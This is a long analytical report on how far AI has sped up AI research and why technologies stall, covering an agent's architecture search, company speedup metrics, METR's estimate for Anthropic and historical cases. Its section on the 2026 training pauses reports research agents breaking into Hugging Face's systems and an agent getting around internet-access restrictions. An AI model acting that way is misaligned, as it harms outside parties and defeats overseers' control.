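*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), from University College Dublin, gives the most detailed account of how such an agent behaves. A single agent had to improve an unusual vision transformer. Vision transformers normally use attention to relate different parts of an image, but this one used it to relate channels, which are the different features that the network calculates for the whole image. Most published advice concerns the normal kind, so the agent couldn't simply follow a known method.

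Over about ten weeks, the agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time, submitting about 150 jobs and using around 2,400 GPU-hours. Before each experiment, it logged the idea and the reason for trying it. It kept the change if accuracy improved and undid it if not.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent. The agent's first idea contributed 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained. It added a small feed-forward network after the attention step, restoring a part that transformers have had since 2017 but the starting design lacked. The final network also had more than three times as many parameters as the first, which may explain some of the gain.

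The remaining work on CIFAR-10 shows a stall in miniature.

| Ideas | What the agent mainly changed | Share accepted | Average gain per accepted idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Basic structure | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | Training settings and layout | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | More settings | 21% | 0.17 points |
| 43–67 | Code, based on published papers | 38% | 0.19 points |

Of the 29 ideas on the plateau, 23 failed. The agent kept making plausible suggestions but did not detect that it had exhausted this type of change. The plateau ended after people gave the agent access to published papers, told it to base its ideas on them and let it change the code more freely. The share of ideas that changed the code, not just the settings, rose from 5 to 76 per cent.

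Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these changes because they all came at once. The recovery was also modest, raising accuracy from 95.10 to 96.59 per cent. This removed about 30 per cent of the remaining errors without any single large advance. Some of the accepted gains were only 0.12 points, or 12 images in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. Improvements that small could be due to chance, and the agent never repeated experiments with different random starting points to check.

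Later stages were less successful. On ImageNet, the agent tried 18 ideas and kept two, which together raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent. Some earlier findings also did not hold for larger models and harder data. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The agent retested such choices only after people told it to adjust the training for the new scale.

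The study covers one run of one agent on one problem, with no human researcher working on the same task for comparison, so it is weak evidence about how long such plateaus usually last. But the log records every idea, including the failures, so it is good evidence about how this agent got stuck.

### Why keep-or-discard is greedy hill-climbing

In greedy hill-climbing, an agent makes one change to the current design and keeps it only if the score rises. Otherwise it returns to the previous design. Both autoresearch and the agent in Dublin follow this rule. The search can get stuck at a design that no single change improves, even when a much better one exists.

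Suppose a network is 80 per cent accurate. Change A lowers its accuracy to 79 per cent and change B lowers it to 78, but the two together raise it to 84. The agent tests each change alone and undoes it, so it finds the combination only if it happens to propose both at once.

A keep-or-discard rule can miss architectural advances because their parts often depend on each other. If an agent had removed recurrence from a translation network in 2016 without adding self-attention and a way to mark word order, the translations would have become much worse, and the rule would have rejected the change. To find the transformer, the agent would have had to make several large changes at once or accept temporarily worse translations.

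Safdar and Saadeldin attribute their agent's small steps mostly to the rule and partly to the language model itself. Even when the instructions allowed bold ideas, the agent went back to small changes for several rounds after a bold one failed. Before the work on ImageNet, people gave it five possible directions, and it tried versions of all five. Near the end of that work, it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another variation of the current design. The split between the rule and the model is a judgement, since nobody ran the same agent under a different rule.

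They suggest keeping several promising designs at once, returning to older ones, and requiring a bold idea at regular intervals. AlphaEvolve and ASI-ARCH already keep many designs, so one that scores slightly worse can still lead to a better one later. Progress can still plateau. In one repeat of the ASI-ARCH search, the best score did not improve between the 20th and 100th designs, but it had improved by the 120th.

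Keeping more designs also can't fix a misleading test. If an architecture is better only in large models, any search that scores small ones will undervalue it. Testing each candidate at a larger scale would help, but the compute required rises quickly. With a fixed amount of compute, a search that uses a hundred times as much on each experiment can run only a hundredth as many.

### Do leading models use architectures found by AI?

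Automated searches have contributed small parts to well-known models, but there is no clear public evidence that an AI search produced the overall architecture of a leading language model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details about their newest models, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

One such part is the Swish function, x / (1 + e^(−x)), which Google researchers selected in 2017 using an automated search. It forms part of SwiGLU, the non-linear function in many current open models. The search deserves only partial credit because other researchers had already proposed the function. SwiGLU brought only a small gain in Gundlach's experiments.

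Another is the squared rectified linear unit from Primer, which Nvidia used in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024. But people designed the largest changes to the architecture of released models since 2017: mixture of experts, and the hybrids of attention and fixed-state layers.

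## How much AI has sped up research so far

Inside the companies that develop them, AI systems mostly write code, run experiments and look for faults, and searching for architectures is only a small part of their work. In 2026 the companies published measurements of how much the systems help. The figures range from less than 2 times to more than 50 times, largely because some describe a single task, some a whole project, and some how fast a company's models improve.

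A large speed-up on one task may speed up the whole project only slightly. Suppose a ten-day experiment is mostly programming, and an agent makes the programming ten times as fast.

| Part of the project | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 6 | 0.6 |
| Choosing the experiment and judging the result | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for the model to train | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4.6 |

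The project becomes only 2.2 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Here p is 0.6, so even an agent that wrote code instantly would make the project at most 2.5 times as fast. The field as a whole might gain less, because additional projects need computing power and may be less valuable than the ones researchers would have chosen first.

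### Single tasks

The largest figure comes from an exercise in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

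The factor of 52 is the speed-up of the program, not of Anthropic's research. It depends on how inefficient the program was at first, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Google's training code evidently had much less room for improvement, since AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent. Anthropic's exercise is better evidence that Claude has improved greatly at this kind of task and now does it better than a skilled person working for several hours.

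Agents used to lose their advantage over people on longer tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, built RE-Bench to compare agents with people on self-contained machine learning problems. In 2025, when GPT-5 was new, the leading models outperformed people for the first two hours and then fell behind, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Anthropic's more recent figures suggest that Claude now does better on difficult work. Its success rate on the company's most open-ended programming tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76 per cent in May 2026, although a Claude model decided which attempts had succeeded.

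Research also requires deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers took a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

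In all of these moments, the person could have chosen better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win about 42 per cent overall. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion, but the test does not show that it has better judgement than the researchers.

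The amount of code written is an even less reliable measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but without Claude the company would probably have left the errors alone, so Claude did not save it four years of work.

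### Whole projects

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that works eight hours and fails still adds a full day to the total.

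OpenAI's success rates are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and the success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could make the agents look more successful than they were. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

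The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown considerably since 2025, so the increase isn't all due to agents.

Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude can take over, using an index based on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as collaboration, in which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

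IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced these figures. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One Claude model investigated how employees did each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was. Using a second model may catch some mistakes, but both could share a tendency to overrate Claude's contribution.

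The index also measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time and Claude reduced that time to zero, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise the agents.

This supervision takes a growing amount of effort. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people. Such an agent works for only two hours of a ten-hour session, so doubling its speed would save just one hour. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of interactive sessions that dealt with setting up, directing or supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Anthropic has also found that its engineers can't review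 code as quickly as Claude writes it.

AI agents have been most successful on projects where people define the problem and the score in advance. In one Anthropic project, agents had to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 per cent in roughly a week. Claude agents scored 97 per cent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

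The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is a better test of research than speeding up a program. But if the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as much working time. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells. As with architecture search, success in small experiments didn't reliably predict success at full scale.

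Agents did worse in an independent test on less clearly defined questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Although two cases can't establish a failure rate, they show that an agent can complete the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

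### Anthropic's overall rate of progress

The best evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

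The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it used to make in 1.9 years. By AI Impacts' formula for a linear trend, this put it 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, so progress sped up but was far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

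The estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Other choices give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi finds the evidence of acceleration convincing but concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

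METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, though with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Applying that share to the measured ratio gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. By this rough calculation, AI has considerably increased Anthropic's rate of progress but has not doubled it.

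Reasoning models could also explain some of the recent progress. Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models best fit three of its four measures of capability. Capability rises two to three times as fast on the reasoning trend. Reasoning models explain the acceleration of 2024 better than they explain METR's result. OpenAI released its first reasoning model more than a year before October 2025, so METR's earlier period already includes much of the change.

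Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reservations from METR. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. The benchmarks also consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may have improved less on other work.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised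 a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Anthropic's published estimates were somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. Later documents accompanying two new models gave estimates of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and its own figure to its inclusion of unreleased models.

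Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model put the factor at around 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them quickly in informal polls. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

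Even if the factor of 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with METR's result. By Amdahl's law, if 55 per cent of a company's work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the company would progress only twice as fast. The remaining 45 per cent could include waiting for experiments, reviewing code and deciding what to try.

Faster overall progress does not necessarily bring the next architectural advance sooner. Anthropic describes the transformer and mixture of experts as rare ideas that arrive years apart, and attributes most progress to scaling models up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this incremental work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and seldom contributes entirely on its own. The capability index combines the effects of all improvements, so it cannot show whether AI has made new architectures easier to find.

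### The training pauses of 2026

The companies have also lost some research time because of safety problems with research agents. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the agents' training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

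Restricting one model does not necessarily slow a company's research as a whole. On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further security rules on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, because it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing used for reinforcement learning on models of this class fell 59.2 per cent. The amount used for other models rose 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the reduction.

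These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as the Astra class (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 = 2.9), and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI's researchers had apparently found other uses for most of the computing power. The figures do not show whether the new experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

The two-week pause ended in August, although some other work was still on hold in early September. Later in September, OpenAI again paused training its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic kept training new models throughout this period. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training in July, between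 August and September, and between September and October.

### Mathematics and the rest of science

Mathematics should be easier to speed up than machine learning, because most proofs need no long experiments and a computer can check some of them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

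A Lean proof confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is interesting, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much faster mathematics is advancing. If agents can write papers faster than people can read them, human review could become a bottleneck, as it has for code at Anthropic.

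There is little sign yet that AI has changed science as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences, looking for breaks in long-term trends after ChatGPT and similar programs appeared in late 2022. The clearest change was in vocabulary. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent, including "underscore", while 199 became rarer, including "good". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then declined. Most trends in the structure of papers continued as before.

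This is evidence about how scientists write. It doesn't measure how quickly they make discoveries, because a discovery that took half as long would produce a paper that looked much the same. The analysis by Bekkerman and colleagues also ends in 2025, before the most capable agents appeared, so it can't detect any recent acceleration.

Even if AI speeds up research, it could also narrow it by leading scientists towards the same questions. In *Nature*, Hao and colleagues linked the use of AI to a narrower range of research topics. Bekkerman's team found no general narrowing after 2022 that they could attribute to language models. Mathematics and physics papers remained about as varied as before. Health and life science papers seemed to become more alike, but much of this came from standard passages on licensing and authors' contributions. Computer science papers did become more alike as more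 researchers turned to deep learning and generative AI, but this trend began well before 2022 and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021.

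## What caused the stalls and what ended them

Economists and historians have proposed several mechanisms that could cause a technology to stall and later end the stall. No single one explains all four cases: superconductors, neural networks, the transformer and protein structure prediction. The table shows how many years each jump would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

| | Superconductors | Neural networks | LSTM to transformer | Protein structure |
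|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stall | 13 years (1973–1986) | About 20 years without a way to train hidden layers, then 26 until AlexNet | No general stall | About 14 years (2002–2016) |
| Main cause | Most physicists searched among alloys | No training method, then too little computing power and data | The LSTM processes words in order, which wastes parallel chips | Programs could not infer which residues touch |
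| What ended it | Two newcomers to the search tried copper oxides | Backpropagation, then graphics processors and ImageNet | Self-attention without recurrence | Related sequences, deep learning and decades of shared data |
| Size of jump | 26 years, then 140 | 3 to 6 years | Under 2 months by translation score, 2 to 4.5 years by compute | About 50 years |
| Visible precursors | Oxides that superconduct at about 13 K (1973, 1975) | Contest wins in 2010 and 2011 | Attention in translation (2014), convolutional translators (2016–2017) | Predicted contacts (2014–2016) |
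| Would more labour of the same kind have helped? | Hardly | Hardly, until about 2007 | By a year or two at most | Somewhat, but the data also had to grow |

A long stall makes the jump after it look larger because it lowers the average rate of progress before the jump. From 1994 to 2002, before the stall, the best protein score rose by about 1.6 points a year. At that rate, the rise from 60 to 92.4 would have taken about 20 years. It took four, so the discontinuity would be 16 years, compared with about 50 when the earlier rate includes the stall.

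Long stalls are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 data series and finds 18 plateaus, which lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test. Some of the possible causes have little to do with the technology itself. For example, falling fuel prices could have reduced the incentive to make tractors more efficient, and several plateaus coincide with the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

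*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested whether technologies improve smoothly or in steps. Across 25 technologies in six markets, a model of sudden steps separated by gaps made better predictions than smooth curves such as Moore's law. Technologies with long gaps between steps also tended to improve in large steps. Superconductors and protein structure prediction fit this pattern, but neural networks had the longest gap, and yet AlexNet's measured jump was small.

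### Exhausted search within one approach

An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the time or effort people spend on it. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) summarises the usual account, in which the same effort brings little improvement at first, more once engineers understand the technology, and less again as it approaches its limits. In this account, a stall is the flat top of one curve, and it ends when somebody starts a new curve with another technology.

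Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure how quickly an approach yields less. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but by the end this growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate would have halved roughly every ten years. This kind of exhaustion slows progress gradually, and a growing workforce can hide it for decades. Bloom and colleagues suggest that adding researchers may have caused some of the decline in productivity, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

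Research in the American economy as a whole has become less productive, even though people replace exhausted technologies with new ones, as electricity followed steam. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Output per unit of research has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, even with new technologies included.

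Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute this interpretation. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending had risen, while the firms' average growth, adjusted for growth in their patents, had fallen. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several applications. But the result makes it less certain that slower growth means researchers have run out of things to discover.

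The niobium alloys are an example of an exhausted approach. By 1971, Matthias expected only another degree or two from improving the best of them. But an approach can also look exhausted when it isn't. According to Sood and Tellis, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and regained the lead.

### A missing complement

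A technology can also be ready before the things it depends on. As long as one part limits the whole, improving the other parts achieves almost nothing. Adner and Kapoor distinguish a product's performance on its own from its performance in use. For example, an electric car with an excellent battery is inconvenient if there are few charging stations. Similarly, nineteenth-century improvements in American machine tools brought users little benefit until drills and cutting materials improved too.

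This description fits neural networks between 1986 and about 2007. Researchers had backpropagation, but improving it further could not make up for slow chips. The description fits the copper oxides poorly, because chemists could have made them in the 1970s.

Complements also affect how fast a new technology replaces an old one. Adner and Kapoor studied ten generations of lithography equipment, introduced between 1972 and 2009, that print circuits onto chips. All ten could outperform their predecessors, but some took over quickly, some slowly and some never. Replacement should be fastest when the new technology needs few new complements and the old one has little room to improve. The transformer needed few new complements because it ran on graphics processors that LSTM researchers already used. A successor would have a harder start, because chip makers and programmers have spent years adapting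 their products to the transformer and continue to make it faster.

### Physical and scale thresholds

Some effects appear only above a critical value. In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission (the splitting of an atomic nucleus) causes k further fissions on average. If k is 0.9, one fission leads to only ten in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. If k is 1.1, the hundredth generation alone contains almost 14,000. A little more uranium can raise k from 0.9 to 1.1. The jump in explosive power in 1945 came from crossing this threshold, and gradual improvements in chemical explosives would never have led to it.

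In machine learning, the effect of scale has been more gradual. The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, rather than appearing suddenly at a critical size. A researcher who tests only very small and very large models could still mistake this steady growth for a threshold.

A physical limit can also cause a stall. For example, no heat engine can convert more than a certain share of heat into work, and engineers who approach this limit have little left to gain. None of the four stalls in the table ended at a known physical limit. The supposed 30 K ceiling for superconductors came from misreading estimates for particular families of materials.

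### Recombination of existing ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as combinations of old ones. With n ideas, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Most pairs are useless, but there are soon more pairs than researchers can test. Progress then depends mainly on how many combinations people can develop.

The transformer roughly fits this theory, because most of its parts had appeared separately by 2016. But counting possible pairs of ideas does not account for whether anyone knows both ideas in a pair. Backpropagation took much longer to reach neural networks because most people who knew the right calculation did not work on them.

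The theory is also hard to test, because almost any invention looks like a combination in hindsight. Bednorz and Müller combined a hypothesis about crystal distortions with a compound from a French article, but the essential discovery was an unknown property of that family of materials, which more combining on paper would not have revealed.

### Neglected development

Progress sometimes stalls because few people develop an idea that already works in principle. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford only began turning it into an injectable drug a decade later. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, attributes the delay largely to scepticism, misunderstanding and disagreement about the substance. Researchers were unsure how well penicillin dissolved, how stable it was and how well it would treat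 infections. Fleming himself insisted that it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body.

By the definition used here, penicillin was neglected more than stalled. This is also the situation where more researchers would most clearly have helped, if someone had assigned them to it. They would still have had practical problems to solve, since the first purification equipment did not produce enough of the drug to save the first patient. Protein structure prediction, by contrast, stalled even though many groups were competing to improve it.

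An early result can lead researchers to neglect an explanation by convincing too many of them that it is wrong. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give the example of peptic ulcers in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. A 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on that explanation nearly disappeared. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a community with varied methods and assumptions is less likely to settle on a wrong answer too early. The ulcer case supports this, but people remember it because the dissenters were right. Most abandoned hypotheses deserve to be abandoned, and continuing to study them all would take time.

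### Institutional blocking

A patent or a regulation can stop people from making improvements they already know how to make. The usual example, James Watt's steam engine patent, is disputed. Earlier engines wasted fuel because they cooled the cylinder at every stroke. In 1769, Watt patented a separate vessel for condensing the steam, so the cylinder could stay hot, and Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that Watt used the patent to hold back rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781.

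They point to what happened afterwards in Cornwall, where coal was expensive and mines used steam engines to pump out water. From 1811, a monthly report published the performance of many of these engines. By the mid-1830s, the average engine raised more than twice as much water with the same amount of coal.

The economists George Selgin and John Turner reply that Watt's patent did not cover high-pressure steam, which much of the later progress depended on. Engines that used it could work without a condenser. Cornish engines also improved little in the decade after the patent expired, which is another problem for Boldrin and Levine. The monthly reports may have mattered more, since they let every engineer see which designs worked best.

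No institution blocked progress for long in any of the four main cases. The closest example came when a patent attorney advised Chu's group to keep the composition of its 93 K superconductor secret, which delayed other laboratories by about two weeks. In protein structure prediction, institutions helped by requiring biologists to share their data.

### What Kuhn's paradigms add

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn explained why capable people continue with an approach that has stopped producing much. Scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions, methods and exemplary solutions that determines which problems seem worth solving. Results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate until scientists lose confidence in it, and those who then propose an alternative are often young or new to the field. Superconductivity before 1986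 fits this account reasonably well. Physicists who followed Matthias's rules had little reason to measure oxides, and Bednorz and Müller had not taken part in the race for the record.

Engineers also work within paradigms. Sood and colleagues give the example of magnetic storage, where firms agreed for thirty years that the goal was to fit more data into the same area. The researchers expected technologies to advance in small, frequent steps when firms agree like this, and in large, rare ones when they don't. Their data are consistent with this, since technologies that had already taken many steps tended to take smaller ones after shorter waits.

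Kuhn also thought that supporters of rival paradigms judge success by different standards, so evidence alone cannot easily settle the dispute. This applies to the argument over perceptrons, in which Minsky and Papert asked what a machine could never compute and Rosenblatt's side asked what it might become. It applies poorly to AlphaFold and the transformer, because supporters and critics already accepted the same test, the CASP contest for AlphaFold and the BLEU score for the transformer, and a clear result quickly persuaded most of them.

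### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed four patterns while studying suspected discontinuities. He presents them as impressions and thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. His examples also come from a collection biased towards abrupt advances. The table applies the patterns to the four cases here.

| Pattern | Superconductors | Neural networks | Transformer | Protein structure |
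|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first version is poor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Progress is faster afterwards | Yes, for a few years | Yes | Partly | Yes, then it slowed |
| Lesser-known advances come first | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts disagree until it works | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little evidence |

**Poor first versions.** The first copper oxide superconductor lost all its resistance only at around 10 K, well below the 23 K of the best alloy. Korzekwa suggests that inventors sacrifice everything else to reach one milestone. For example, the first aircraft to cross the Atlantic non-stop took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. His main exception is nuclear weapons, because scarce materials and wartime urgency forced the scientists to solve many practical problems before the first test. The transformer is another exception, since it beat every earlier system on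 English–German translation when it was first published. However, researchers in a field with standard benchmarks rarely publish a design that loses to the existing one, so the transformer's poor early versions probably remain unknown.

Progress sometimes sped up after a breakthrough. Before the laser, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years, but AI Impacts' list of plateaus records no progress for 19 years from 1976. The superconductor record rose fourteen times as fast from 1987 as it had before, then stalled in 1993. Computer chips are a counterexample, because their progress stayed smooth through several changes of technology. The transformer fits the pattern only partly, since refinements after 2017 brought small gains and much of the later improvement came from training larger models.

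**Precursors.** Korzekwa often found that progress just before a famous invention was fast enough to shrink or remove the suspected discontinuity. He admits that this may only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000. The superconductor record did not move for 13 years before the jump, and the oxides that reached 13 K in the 1970s stood out as precursors only afterwards. Many odd results lead nowhere, so precursors are of limited use as warning signs.

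**Expert disagreement.** Few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to work. Korzekwa adds that such experts usually agree about the problem and know what they do not know. Similarly, before the transformer, several groups wanted to remove recurrence but tried different replacements. But experts also disagree in many fields that never produce a jump, so disagreement is weak evidence that one is near.

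### Concentration after a breakthrough

A successful approach might make the next one harder to find by attracting nearly all researchers. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that a successor has to combine ideas the current approach has not yet absorbed, and that fewer such ideas remain if most researchers move to the current approach. Economic models usually treat the difficulty of research as a property of the ideas, but in this argument it depends partly on how researchers divide their attention.

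Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated how unevenly each year's papers were spread across keywords. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes. If n keywords appear in x₁, x₂, …, xₙ papers, in ascending order, it is:

G = 2(1x₁ + 2x₂ + … + nxₙ) / (n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)) − (n + 1)/n

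The coefficient is 0 if four keywords have two papers each, and 50/32 − 5/4, or 0.31, if they have 1, 1, 2 and 4 papers. In the real data, it stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more unequal, with their coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

Over the same period, AI grew from 40 to more than 55 per cent of computer science papers. That growth alone would make AI's vocabulary more common, so the higher coefficient does not necessarily mean that AI researchers study a narrower range of questions.

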